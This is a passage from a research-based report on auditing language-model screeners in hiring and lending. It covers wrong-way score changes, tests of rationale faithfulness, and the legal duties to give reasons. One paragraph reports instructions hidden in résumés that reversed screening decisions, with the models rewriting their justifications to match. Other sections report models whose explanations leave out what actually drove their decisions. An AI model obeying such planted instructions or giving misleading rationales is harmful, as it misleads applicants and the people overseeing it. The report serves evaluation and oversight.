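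Four open-weight models judged every version 20 times at temperature zero. The researchers compared six output formats: a shortlist decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four.

Most of the changes in score did not show up in the shortlist decisions. In the backend engineer example, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted all three versions every time, although their average scores were 59.5, 72.0 and 81.2. This makes sense because all three scores are above 53, the cut-off that best matched the model's shortlist decisions.

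For the scores, an appendix gives the share of jobs in which the average moved in the expected direction. The remaining jobs, out of 14 for each model, are:

| Model | One preferred qualification added | Three added | One required qualification removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

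These counts are upper limits on wrong-way movement because they include jobs where the score stayed the same. After one addition, the average score failed to rise in 12 of the 56 combinations of job and model (21%), so it fell in anywhere from zero to 21% of them. Individual falls can also be missed, because a job counts as a success if its average score rose, even if one version of the résumé scored lower.

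Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores probably stayed the same in many cases. Its average score fell for all 14 jobs when applicants lacked three requirements, so it could recognise differences in qualifications. But its average score rose for only nine jobs when applicants gained three preferred qualifications, perhaps because it already gave high scores to those who met every requirement.

#### Four effects with the wrong sign

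Roy and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the effect of each qualification on the score, and published the estimates for two of the 14 jobs. Four of the 48 effects go the wrong way:

| Job | Edit | Model | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital operations manager | Hospital information system experience added | MiniMax-M3 | −1.82 |
| Hospital operations manager | Hospital information system experience added | Nemotron-3-Ultra | −0.56 |
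| Backend engineer | Automated testing experience removed | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.96 |
| Backend engineer | Automated testing experience removed | Nemotron-3-Ultra | +0.68 |

The first row shows the closest case in this study to a wrong-way change after an improving edit. The same experience raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 2.79 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 1.10, so the penalty did not appear in every model. It was also small compared with the 19.55-point drop when GPT-OSS-120B scored the backend engineer without evidence of database skills.

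The published tables give no margins of error for these effects, so chance may explain some of them. Averaging may also explain the effect of the added experience, as with the analyst's extra certificate.

It is also unclear whether human recruiters would have called every edit an improvement. The 15 domain experts made 186 judgements about résumés with one qualification added or removed, and 79.6% matched the intended order. In the other 20.4%, the expert saw no difference or preferred the version that was meant to be weaker. The form highlighted the edited text, so the experts probably did not miss it. The tester would need to know how the experts judged a given edit before calling a two-point fall after it an error.

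#### Missed qualifications and order effects

With the checklist format, all four models reliably identified added qualifications but often missed removals. MiniMax-M3 identified a missing required qualification in only 26% of cases, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Yet the average score MiniMax-M3 gave fell in 12 of 14 jobs after one removal. Its scores therefore reflected missing evidence that its checklist often failed to report. This is a reason not to use a model's own checklist to confirm what influenced its score.

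When the models compared two résumés, all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Those two models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but this doesn't necessarily follow, because the models could also declare a tie.

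The researchers also tried all 24 possible orders of four résumés. The strongest résumé was most likely to be picked when it came last, and its chances fell as it moved towards the top. Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for the first position, so a tester can't assume which position helps. Order may also explain some of the wrong picks in Castleman and colleagues' pairs. They randomized the order so that neither applicant would benefit overall, but a model could still pick the weaker applicant in a pair because of where the résumé appeared.

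### An older count from bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 with criminal records, using the news organisation ProPublica's data on real suspects. For each of 1,560 suspects, they wrote ten altered records, five better and five worse. Each alteration changed one or two facts, such as the number of earlier crimes or whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail.

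At a temperature of zero, they found inconsistent decisions for 78 suspects, or 5.0%. A breakdown in the appendix shows that these include changes to or from "undecided", an answer the model sometimes gave, although the main text describes all 78 as refusals of bail that changed when the record got worse. The model fully reversed its decision for only 10 suspects, or 0.6%. It switched from refusing bail to granting it for three suspects when their records got worse, and from granting bail to refusing it for seven when their records got better. The rate per edit is lower still, since there were ten edits per suspect.

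The result also depended on the settings. At a temperature of 0.5, the researchers found 21 inconsistent cases and only two full reversals.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that the violation rate was low in the bail test because each case contained only a few facts, so the model could apply a simple rule. They found many more violations when they asked models to forecast quantities that can move in only one direction over time, such as a world record. GPT-3.5-turbo's forecasts strongly violated this constraint in 42.0% of questions and GPT-4's in 16.0%. A full job application is more complicated than a short criminal record, so the bail result isn't a reliable guide to hiring.

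Research since then has focused on résumés, but most of it doesn't count wrong-way changes separately. Chen and Xiao, for example, had models score each résumé on its own and counted how often the stronger candidate got the higher score. The failures on that measure include ties as well as cases in which the weaker candidate scored higher.

Some evidence suggests that a model could penalise an added strength because it makes the applicant seem overqualified. *Thought Branches* measured how sentences in a model's reasoning about an IT job affected its decision to interview a candidate. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified, for example because an earlier role was more senior, were among those that pushed the model most strongly towards rejection. The experiment didn't add seniority to any résumé, so it doesn't show how often models penalise an applicant for an added strength.

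### Credit scores, incomes and loan numbers

There is even less direct evidence for lending. The most useful study is *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, which tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Each application listed a credit score, an income, a loan amount, a location and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The two applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name.

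Approvals became steadily more common as credit scores rose above about 600, and the model became more confident. The pattern was similar when it gave a rating from 0 to 9 instead of a decision. On average, the model responded to credit scores in the right direction. But the researchers compared groups of applicants with different credit scores rather than raising one applicant's score and keeping everything else the same.

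The applications also listed incomes between $40,000 and $150,000. The researchers used income only as a control in their regressions and didn't report its effect, so the study doesn't show how the model would respond if the borrower's income rose from $58,000 to $64,000.

The name test provides a baseline for such an experiment. Changing only the name altered the decision in 22 of the 1,500 pairs. The model approved only the applicant with a White-associated name in 12 pairs and only the applicant with a Black-associated name in 10, a difference that chance easily explains. An edit with no bearing on credit risk can therefore change about 0.7% of applications from approval to rejection. If a tester raised the income in 1,500 applications and found 10 new rejections, that would be no more than the name change produced.

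A model can also pass a monotonicity test by ignoring the application. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models often approved everyone or rejected everyone, and with the standard data format none beat a simple statistical model. A model that gives everyone the same verdict never moves the wrong way when a strength improves, but it doesn't reward the improvement either. A tester should first check that the model distinguishes between applicants.

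Azime and colleagues also tested which parts of an application influenced the models. They replaced one field at a time with other values from the data and measured how much the model's support for a given answer changed. In the US data, the loan's ID number influenced most decisions. An ID such as LP002101 has no bearing on whether the borrower will repay, so it should have had no effect.

The researchers describe this part of their work as inconclusive, and the published charts for the US data cover only two applications. The method measures changes in the model's support for an answer, so it doesn't show how many verdicts would change if only the ID changed. The finding is still a good reason to use a changed reference number as a control when testing the borrower's income.

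The quality of an application's writing can also affect the decision. In one pair from Arcuschin and colleagues, a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 applied for a $3,064 loan. The model approved the application in flawless English but rejected a copy full of grammatical errors, describing the same credit score as too low in its reasoning. This is only one pair, but it shows that a model's response to a credit score may depend on the surrounding text.

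Most other lending studies can't show whether a higher income or a better credit score ever lowers a rating, because they test for bias and deliberately keep applicants' finances fixed. In the loan prompt from *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), for example, every applicant has an income of $50,000, a credit score of 680 and $5,000 in savings. Only race, sex, age, citizenship and education vary.

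### The rates compared

The percentages below have different denominators, so they can't be ranked or averaged. The studies of clinical trials and lending are the closest available evidence on stated reasons and credit features, but they don't report how often models moved the wrong way.

| Study | Edit | Models | Wrong-way rate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castleman and colleagues | One relevant qualification added or removed | Nine, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | About 22% of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, 1% to 3% for the others | Calculated from pooled shares, and models could decline to choose |
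| Roy and colleagues | One preferred qualification added | Four open-weight models | At most 21% of job and model combinations | Counts unchanged scores together with falls |
| Fluri and colleagues | Criminal record made better or worse | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.0% of suspects, or 0.6% for full reversals | Old model, and bail decisions based on a few facts |
| *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* | Stated reasons for rejection removed | Systems including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | None possible, but 35% to 51% of verdicts stayed the same | Patients already rejected, and some faulty edits |
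| *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* | Different credit scores across applicants | Gemma 3 12B | Not measured, though average approvals rose with scores above about 600 | Doesn't raise one applicant's score at a time |
| Azime and colleagues | One field replaced with other values | Medium-sized open models | Not measured, though the loan ID influenced most US decisions | Inconclusive, and doesn't count changed verdicts |

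## What a wrong-way change shows about the stated reason

Suppose the analyst's score falls from 74 to 71 when her grade average rises from 3.4 to 3.7. The drop recurs over many runs, and changing an irrelevant number in her file leaves the score at 74. The screener has made a mistake, but its first rationale may still have been accurate, because it was given for the application with the 3.4 average, not the edited one.

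### Four explanations for the same fall

The simplest explanation is that the screener marks applicants down for good grades, so her 3.4 average hurt her even though the rationale listed it as a strength. The tester can check this by also lowering her average. If a 3.1 average scores 77, the screener scores applicants higher for worse grades throughout this range, and the rationale was wrong.

Grades may instead help only up to a point. The applicant might score 70 with a 3.1 average, 74 with a 3.4, 75 with a 3.5 and 71 with a 3.7. The penalty at 3.7 is still a mistake, but the first rationale was accurate, because her 3.4 average earned a higher score than a lower average would have. The score drops at 3.7 under both explanations, so testing a lower grade matters as much as testing a higher one. The lower grade should stay above any minimum the employer has set, since falling below it would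 reduce the score by itself.

The grade may also interact with something else in the file. The analyst has had the same job title for four years, and the screener may treat a 3.7 average with no promotion as a warning sign. The tester can add a promotion to both copies and repeat the comparison. If the better grade now raises the score from 76 to 78, the lack of a promotion was part of the reason it lowered the score before. This doesn't remove the doubt about the stated reason, which was about her actual file. The employer would still need to show that a 3.4 average helped in a file without a promotion, which the tester can also check by lowering the grade.

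The last explanation is that the edit drew attention to the strength and so changed how much it counted. This is unlikely when only one digit changes, but a longer or warmer reference could easily have this effect. Adding an irrelevant passage about garden tools doesn't rule this out, because the passage doesn't draw attention to the manager's opinion. A better check is to draw attention to the reference without making its praise stronger, for example by adding that the manager signed it and can confirm it by phone. These details could make the praise slightly more credible, so if the applicant did worse after this edit, that would be especially strong evidence for this explanation.

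| Explanation | Follow-up edit | Supporting result | Was the first rationale right about the strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | Weaken the strength | Score rises | No |
| Turning point | Try a weaker version and a smaller improvement | Score peaks in between | Yes, if the weaker version scores below the original |
| Interaction | Change the other factor in both copies | The improvement now raises the score | Only if weakening the strength lowers the score in the actual file |
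| Shift of attention | Draw attention to the strength without improving it | Score falls | Open to argument |

Each follow-up edit needs its own repeated runs, and more than one explanation can hold for the same applicant.

### When every weight is positive and the score still falls

The basic reply to the holistic-weighing excuse, that nothing else in the file changed, can fail if the edit shifts the screener's attention. Suppose a screener rates an applicant's reference 7 and her skills test 9, and gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Her score is 8.6. The tester improves the reference, which now earns an 8, but the warmer letter also draws more attention and its weight grows to 0.5:

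$$0.2 \times 7 + 0.8 \times 9 = 8.6 \qquad\qquad 0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 9 = 8.5$$

Every weight is positive, the reference is better and the test result is the same, yet the score has fallen. The other two combinations show why:

| | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rated 7 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Reference rated 8 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

The better reference raises the applicant's score under either set of weights, but the new weights lower it whichever reference she has, because they move weight from her best result to a weaker one. The edit changed both the reference and the weights, and her score fell slightly because the new weights lowered it by more than the better reference raised it.

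The excuse only works under certain conditions. If the test earns *T*, the reference earns *R* and the reference has weight *w*, the score is:

$$S = T - w(T - R)$$

The score falls only if the reference's weight multiplied by the gap between the two ratings increases. Here that product rose from 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Because the edit halved the gap, the weight had to more than double for the score to fall. If the improved reference is rated at least as high as the test result, increasing its weight can't lower the score.

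The tester can therefore lower the skills test result in both copies until it earns only a 7. With the same weights as before, the improvement would then raise the overall score from 7.0 to 7.5. If the score falls, the shift of weight can't be why.

A weighted average of an 8 and a 9 can't be lower than 8 if the weights are positive, so a change in weights couldn't explain a fall to 7.8. But an outsider can't see the ratings, and an employer could reply that they had changed too. The employer would then have to explain why a warmer reference earned a lower rating, or why an unchanged skills test did.

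Suppose the excuse fits, and weight really did shift. Was it false that the reference counted in her favour?

An employer can argue that the stated reason was true because it described only the first score, in which the reference had a positive weight. With the same weights and a reference rated 6, the applicant would have scored 8.4 instead of 8.6. The weights changed only in the edited copy.

The applicant can reply that the weights are part of how the screener responds to references, so if a better reference attracts more weight and her score drops as a result, the better reference lowered her score. Someone who reads that her reference helped will reasonably expect a better one not to hurt. Even the original reference did no good in an ordinary sense, because she would have scored 9 if the screener had put all its weight on the skills test.

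They disagree because one compares the reference with a worse one, another with a better one, and the third with no reference at all. The employer's comparison is closest to what the rationale claimed, but it assumes that the weights would have stayed the same with a worse reference. The tester can check this assumption by weakening the reference. If the score falls, the rationale was right in the employer's sense. If it rises, the employer's defence also fails.

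Even if the employer wins this argument, the rationale is incomplete because it omits the prominence of the reference, which influenced the score. The employer also has to admit that its screener can give an applicant a lower score for getting a better reference.

### Reading the second rationale

The model also gives a rationale for the improved copy, which can suggest where to look first. Each row applies when the score has fallen.

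| Second rationale | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Describes the applicant as overqualified or likely to leave | A turning point, so the first rationale may have been accurate |
| Objects to something that didn't change, such as the lack of a promotion | An interaction |
| Discusses the raised strength at length and other merits only briefly | A shift of attention |
| Praises the raised strength again and raises no new objection | An unfaithful rationale |

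The last row is the strongest sign of unfaithfulness because the two rationales can't explain the two scores. Both list the same merits, yet the score fell when one of those merits was improved. Either the praised strength lowered the score or something else did. This doesn't prove that the model counted the strength against the applicant, because a shift of attention could also lower the score while leaving the praise intact, as in the case of the reference rated 8.

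Finding the word "overqualified" in the model's reasoning doesn't show what lowered the score either. Human recruiters do penalise overqualified applicants, so the word is a plausible excuse whatever the cause. *Thought Branches* measured how sentences in a model's reasoning affected its decisions. In its detailed results, "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of an interview by 2.7 percentage points for one résumé, but "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four others. One possible reason is that earlier sentences about seniority had already lowered the chance. A reader couldn't have known from the words alone that two sentences with nearly the same meaning had opposite effects.

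A model may also adjust its reasons to fit a decision. In a separate experiment, Roy and colleagues tried to change screening decisions with unauthorised requests, some from users and some hidden in résumés. The requests reversed 93 decisions, and in all 93 the justification gained a new problem, such as a contradiction with the résumé. This happened in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision held. In one example, the model first reported that a candidate did not meet the requirements, then that the same résumé did. The result shows how readily a model's account of the evidence can change to match its decision, although a direct request is a much stronger influence than a better grade.

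The tester should therefore compare many rationales for each copy, not just one. Suppose "overqualified" appears in 1 of 20 rationales for the original and 14 of 20 for the improved copy, a real difference in what the screener writes. The tester can then split the improved copy's 20 scores by whether the rationale used the word. If the 14 scores with the word average 69 and the other 6 average 75, the objection is associated with lower scores. If both groups average 71, the word probably had little to do with the score.

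*From Plausible to Actionable* warns that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. Testers should therefore use an identical request for reasons with both copies. If they ask a follow-up question to get a second rationale, they should keep it separate from the first.

### Why an unchanged verdict proves little

If the analyst still scores 74 with a 3.7 average, the screener may already give full credit for a 3.4, or the gain from the better grade may have cancelled out a side effect of the edit. The unchanged score therefore doesn't establish that the rationale passed the test or that her grades never mattered. An accept-or-reject verdict can also stay the same when the underlying score changes.

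A decision can have several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the screener accepts anyone who earns at least $50,000 or has spent at least five years in one job. The borrower earns $58,000 and has spent six years in one job, so he qualifies on either ground.

| Income | Years in the job | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $58,000 | 6 | Accept |
| $45,000 | 6 | Accept |
| $58,000 | 3 | Accept |
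| $45,000 | 3 | Reject |

Changing either fact alone makes no difference, although both are good reasons for accepting him. The *but-for test* checks whether the outcome would have been different without one factor, and it fails when several causes would each have been enough. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) addresses this problem in formal models of argument by changing several factors together and holding others at their actual values. The tester can do something similar by setting the borrower's job tenure to three years in every copy and then varying his income.

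*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies people who fix the stated reason for their rejection and are rejected again. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Under the rules, either fact bars it from admission. The model Gemma-4-12B was given the rules and the application, and its explanation was that the family's assets were too high. This was true, but a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be rejected again because of the home.

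Arunkumar V tested when an explanation gives the applicant something that works. Let *C* be the facts that the explanation cites and the applicant can change without asking for something different. Let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be the independent reasons, each a smallest set of facts that is enough for a denial. Changing the cited facts can reverse the decision only if they include at least one fact from every reason:

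$$C \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i$$

The family's explanation cites only assets, so it covers just one of the two reasons. If all the reasons share a fact, citing that fact is enough.

The study covered seven sets of rules, for computer access and for US food, housing and student aid. In six of them, when a denial had at least two independent reasons, no single fix was enough in 95% to 100% of cases. In the seventh, a set of access rules modelled on GitHub, the reasons shared a fact about the user's role, so fixing any one of them was enough. Denials with several reasons were common. Of the 2,292 combinations of facts that led to a denial of public housing, 2,204 had at least two reasons, although real applicants won't be spread evenly over those combinations.

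Twenty language models then explained a sample of the denials. When there were several reasons, five leading commercial models cited facts that could reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of cases. Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in 23% to 70% of cases. When there were four or more reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%.

Checking whether the explanations were true did not reveal which ones would fail. Arunkumar V measured how well a check separates explanations that can work from those that can't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking that the explanation named a true reason scored 0.49, while asking GPT-6 Luna whether acting on the explanation would succeed scored 0.97. Asking for every applicable rule raised the share of explanations that could work by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models with the most room to improve.

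These results apply best to screeners that only accept or reject and that treat some requirements as absolute, such as a minimum income. If such a screener rejects an applicant for a low income and a missed payment, raising the income may not change the decision, even though the low income was a true reason. Similarly, the objections that matching systems gave for rejecting patients could have been true reasons in some of the cases where the systems still rejected the patient after researchers had removed those objections.

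The study's findings apply less well to scores. In a rule system, each reason for rejection is enough to block the application, so fixing one of two doesn't change the decision. In most scoring, faults add up, and fixing one should raise the score even if the applicant stays below the cut-off. The models in the study also explained decisions made by rules that Arunkumar V could inspect. When a screener explains its own verdict, nobody has a list of its true reasons to compare with the stated ones.

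When a verdict has several independent reasons behind it, improving one strength may leave the verdict unchanged. Those reasons can't explain why the verdict would get worse, so an employer can't use them to excuse a wrong-way change.

### What other tests of stated reasons detect

Most tests of stated reasons check whether an explanation mentions the factors that influenced a decision. Many would miss a screener that lists the analyst's grades as a strength but gives her a lower score because of them.

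In an early example from 2023, Atanasova and colleagues looked for inserted words that changed a model's answer but that its explanation didn't mention. One task was to decide whether a description of a picture supported a statement. When the statement changed from "A tall person in a suit" to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched its answer from "neutral" to "contradiction". It explained that a man is not a tall person and didn't mention blue.

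The researchers tried inserting both random words and words chosen by a second model. For 31% to 59% of texts, depending on the model and task, they found an insertion that influenced the model's answer but wasn't mentioned in its explanation. They searched through many insertions for each text, so these figures aren't the share of all explanations that are unfaithful.

They also tested whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the same answer. In a common-sense task, they replaced part of the input with the model's own explanation, and the answer changed in 23% to 40% of cases. In hiring, a tester could give the screener only the strengths it had cited and check whether it still shortlists the analyst.

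*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a newer form of the insertion test. It adds one factor to a prompt, then checks whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentions the factor. The explanation counts as faithful if both happened or neither did. Suppose the analyst's application gains a strong reference, the screener switches from shortlisting to rejecting her, and the rationale praises the reference. The explanation would count as faithful, even though the praise implies that the reference helped her and adding it led to her rejection.

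Matton and colleagues measure how much each fact influences a model's answer, not just whether it does. They change or remove one fact at a time, collect 50 answers to each version, and calculate how much the answer probabilities change. They then correlate the size of each fact's effect with how often the model's explanations cite it. A score of 1 means the model cites facts in proportion to their influence.

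| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Each score comes from only 30 questions, so the margins of error are wide. For GPT-3.5 on social bias, the likely range is 0.42 to 1.00. The individual cases are more informative. GPT-3.5 chose a female nursing applicant over a male one 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, and its explanations never mentioned gender. In a medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude never cited it in its explanations. Claude nearly always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

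This method is good at finding hidden influences and stated reasons that don't affect the decision, but it doesn't measure the direction of an influence. A better grade that raises an applicant's chance of acceptance from 50% to 70% has the same measured effect, 0.08, as one that lowers it from 50% to 30%. A screener could therefore get a perfect score even if it penalised every strength it praised.

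Asking a reader to predict the model's behaviour takes direction into account. A reader who is told that grades helped the analyst will expect a better grade not to hurt her, so a wrong-way change would count as a failed prediction. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations raised the accuracy of such predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote them. But in the same study's dilemma about pedestrians, one model swerved, contrary to its own explanation, after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation.

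Another approach has the model test its own explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), ten open models classified film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model then tried to reverse its answer with the smallest possible edit, and classified the edited text. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

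The researchers also asked the models to identify the main reason for their answer before editing. The edits became smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but they reversed the answer less often. So the reasons that looked best to people were not always the ones that changed the model's answer.

The tester could ask the screener for the smallest change to the analyst's application that would turn her shortlisting into a rejection. If the screener suggests a lower grade and then rejects her with that grade, the result supports its claim that her grade helped. If her score rises instead, the screener has wrongly predicted how it would respond to an edit it chose. A failure to reverse the verdict is weaker evidence against the claim, because the change may have been too small.

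#### Stated and measured directions in credit

The closest tests to an improving edit come from finance, where researchers have compared a model's stated direction for a factor's effect with the direction they measured. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four small open models whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect on predictions of company bankruptcy, loan repayment or the expiry of finance workers' licences.

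The researchers then measured the actual direction of each feature's effect with *SHAP*, a method that estimates how much each feature moved a prediction by replacing features with typical values in different combinations. They classed an effect as positive if the feature's contribution tended to rise with its value. This table shows the share of features for which the stated and measured directions agreed. Random guessing would produce 33% agreement.

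| Model | Loan repayment | Loan repayment, with a brief explanation | All three tasks, with a brief explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.7% | 66.7% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.7% | 58.3% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.0% | 58.3% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.3% | 25.0% | 29.4% |

The loan data had only 12 numerical features, so each one accounts for more than 8 percentage points. Disagreements also include cases where one of the two directions was neutral, which are less serious than reversals. Still, even the best model was wrong on a third of the loan features, including some of those that influenced it most.

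These models answered a general question about each feature, without seeing an applicant. The researchers suspect that the models relied on the features' names, since words like "profit" or "liabilities" sound good or bad. A rationale for a particular applicant might be more accurate, or it might draw on the same associations. The models were also small and weak at the tasks. A current screener could do better, but that would need to be tested.

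Summarising a feature's effect as a single direction can also hide a point where the effect reverses. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) examined whole curves of feature effects for three open models, using real loans from the lender LendingClub. All three models stated that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. The measured effect agreed for two of them, but for Gemma-2-9B a high ratio counted in the borrower's favour. If a tester reduced such a borrower's debts, the score could fall while the rationale still listed low debt as a strength.

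Some lenders use a conventional model for the score and a language model only to explain it. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system with Microsoft's Phi-2. They gave Phi-2 the four factors that had most influenced an applicant's score and told it whether each had raised or lowered the risk. In the case they audited, Phi-2 described three of the four as raising the risk when they had lowered it. One case doesn't give an error rate, and Phi-2 is old and small, but the case shows that a rationale can get a factor's direction wrong even when the correct direction is in the prompt. In such a system, a fall in the score after a strength is improved would be evidence about the scoring model, and the tester would need to check the rationale separately.

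Pratama and Tseng also found that income raised the estimated risk for about half of the applicants they examined and lowered it for the other half. A sensible model could produce this split, although they treat it as a sign of instability. SHAP compares each applicant with typical ones, so even if more income always lowers the estimated risk, SHAP will show income raising the risk for applicants who earn less than average and lowering it for those who earn more.

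The borrower's $58,000 could therefore count against him by this measure, while a raise to $64,000 would improve his chances. Conversely, his income could count in his favour compared with a typical applicant's, yet a raise could lower his chances if the screener has a turning point at $60,000. Before calling the rationale false, the tester has to decide which comparison it refers to. A wrong-way change contradicts the claim that a higher income makes him a safer borrower, but not the claim that his income is better than most.

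## Using a failed test in hiring and lending

Suppose a lender's screener accepts the borrower in nearly every run at an income of $58,000 but usually rejects him at $64,000, and the controls rule out side effects of the edit. If the lender's staff find this, they can change the screener. The borrower could hardly have found it himself, because he can't send the lender dozens of versions of his application.

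### Who can run the test

To run the test, someone needs access to the screener as the organisation has configured it, the rationales for the original applications, and enough queries for controls and re-runs.

| Tester | Usual access | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Employer or lender | Its own prompt, criteria, past applications and rationales | Warning of changes that the vendor makes to the model |
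| Vendor | The software, the settings and the choice of model version | Each customer's criteria, and what the customer does with the score |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | A working copy of the configured screener, and saved rationales |
| Regulator | Legal powers to demand records and answers | A safe way to send invented applications |
| Rejected applicant | The decision, and sometimes reasons or data | The screener itself |

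An auditor should choose the applications and write the edits without showing them to the organisation first. Otherwise the organisation could offer only cases it has already checked. The auditor also needs evidence that the test copy matches the live system, and can get it by running a few past applications through the copy and checking that the scores are roughly the same as before.

*Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, is giving bank examiners a framework for reviewing AI. An examiner could ask a bank to run the test and hand over every reply, including those that show nothing wrong.

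### What a rejected applicant can find out

A rejected applicant might paste her application into a public chatbot, raise her grade average and ask for a new score. If the score falls, she has found a fault in the chatbot but learned very little about the employer's screener. Even if both run on the same model, the employer's system has its own instructions, job criteria and output format. It may also give the model only part of her file, or compare her with other applicants. Rewording the prompt alone doubled Llama 3.1 8B's rate of wrong picks in software engineering. If the chatbot passes the test, the employer's screener could still have the fault.

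Sending an altered application to the real employer or lender is a worse idea. The application would contain a grade or income that isn't hers, so submitting it as genuine could be fraud.

Correcting a real mistake in an application avoids the need to invent an improving edit. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. The state has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). If a bank has recorded a customer's income as $58,000 when he earns $64,000, the correction is an improving edit. But because the bank has already rejected him, the decision can't get worse, and he would have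 to see his scores from before and after the correction to notice a fall.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives people who are refused credit a right to the specific, principal reasons. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that these reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

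These duties apply to refusals, but the test starts with a strength that the screener cited. The lender accepted our borrower, so it owes him no such reasons. The test is more useful in reverse. Suppose the lender rejects an applicant who earns $64,000 and gives "length of employment" as the only reason. A tester lowers his income to $58,000 and changes nothing else, and the screener now accepts him in nearly every run. The higher income made the difference, so its absence from the notice is good evidence that the lender left out a principal reason.

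If the notice had listed "income", the same result would prove much less. Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". "Income" can therefore be an accurate reason even if the screener penalised the applicant for earning too much. The commentary also requires lenders to disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, so an odd reason doesn't by itself break this rule.

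One method in the commentary for choosing which reasons a lender gives is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant got 20 points for income against an average of 28, and 15 for job tenure against an average of 17. Income has the larger shortfall, so the lender lists it first. Like SHAP, this method compares the applicant with other people, so income can be a correct reason even if a raise would have lowered his score.

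The commentary has separate rules for scoring systems and for "judgmental" ones, where the reasons must relate to what the person making the decision actually reviewed. It doesn't mention language models. A model that reads a whole file and returns a decision has no list of scored factors, and no person has reviewed the file, so lawyers could argue about which rule applies.

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists three circulars related to AI as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The first, from 2022, covered complex algorithms. According to a summary by Krieg DeVault, a law firm, it said that a lender can't excuse a breach because its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. A 2023 circular covered the sample forms that lenders use for their reasons, and a 2024 circular covered algorithmic scores in hiring. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by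 the CFPB* quotes the Bureau's notice, which calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but says the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

The Bureau withdrew its interpretation of the rules, but the regulation and its commentary remain. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. None of this helps the analyst, because Regulation B covers credit, not jobs.

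### Explanations under EU law

European law offers people more help. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to heise online's *ECJ*, the contract was worth ten euros, and the data that the credit agency disclosed to her showed very good creditworthiness. Her position was much like that of an applicant who is rejected with a rationale that lists only strengths.

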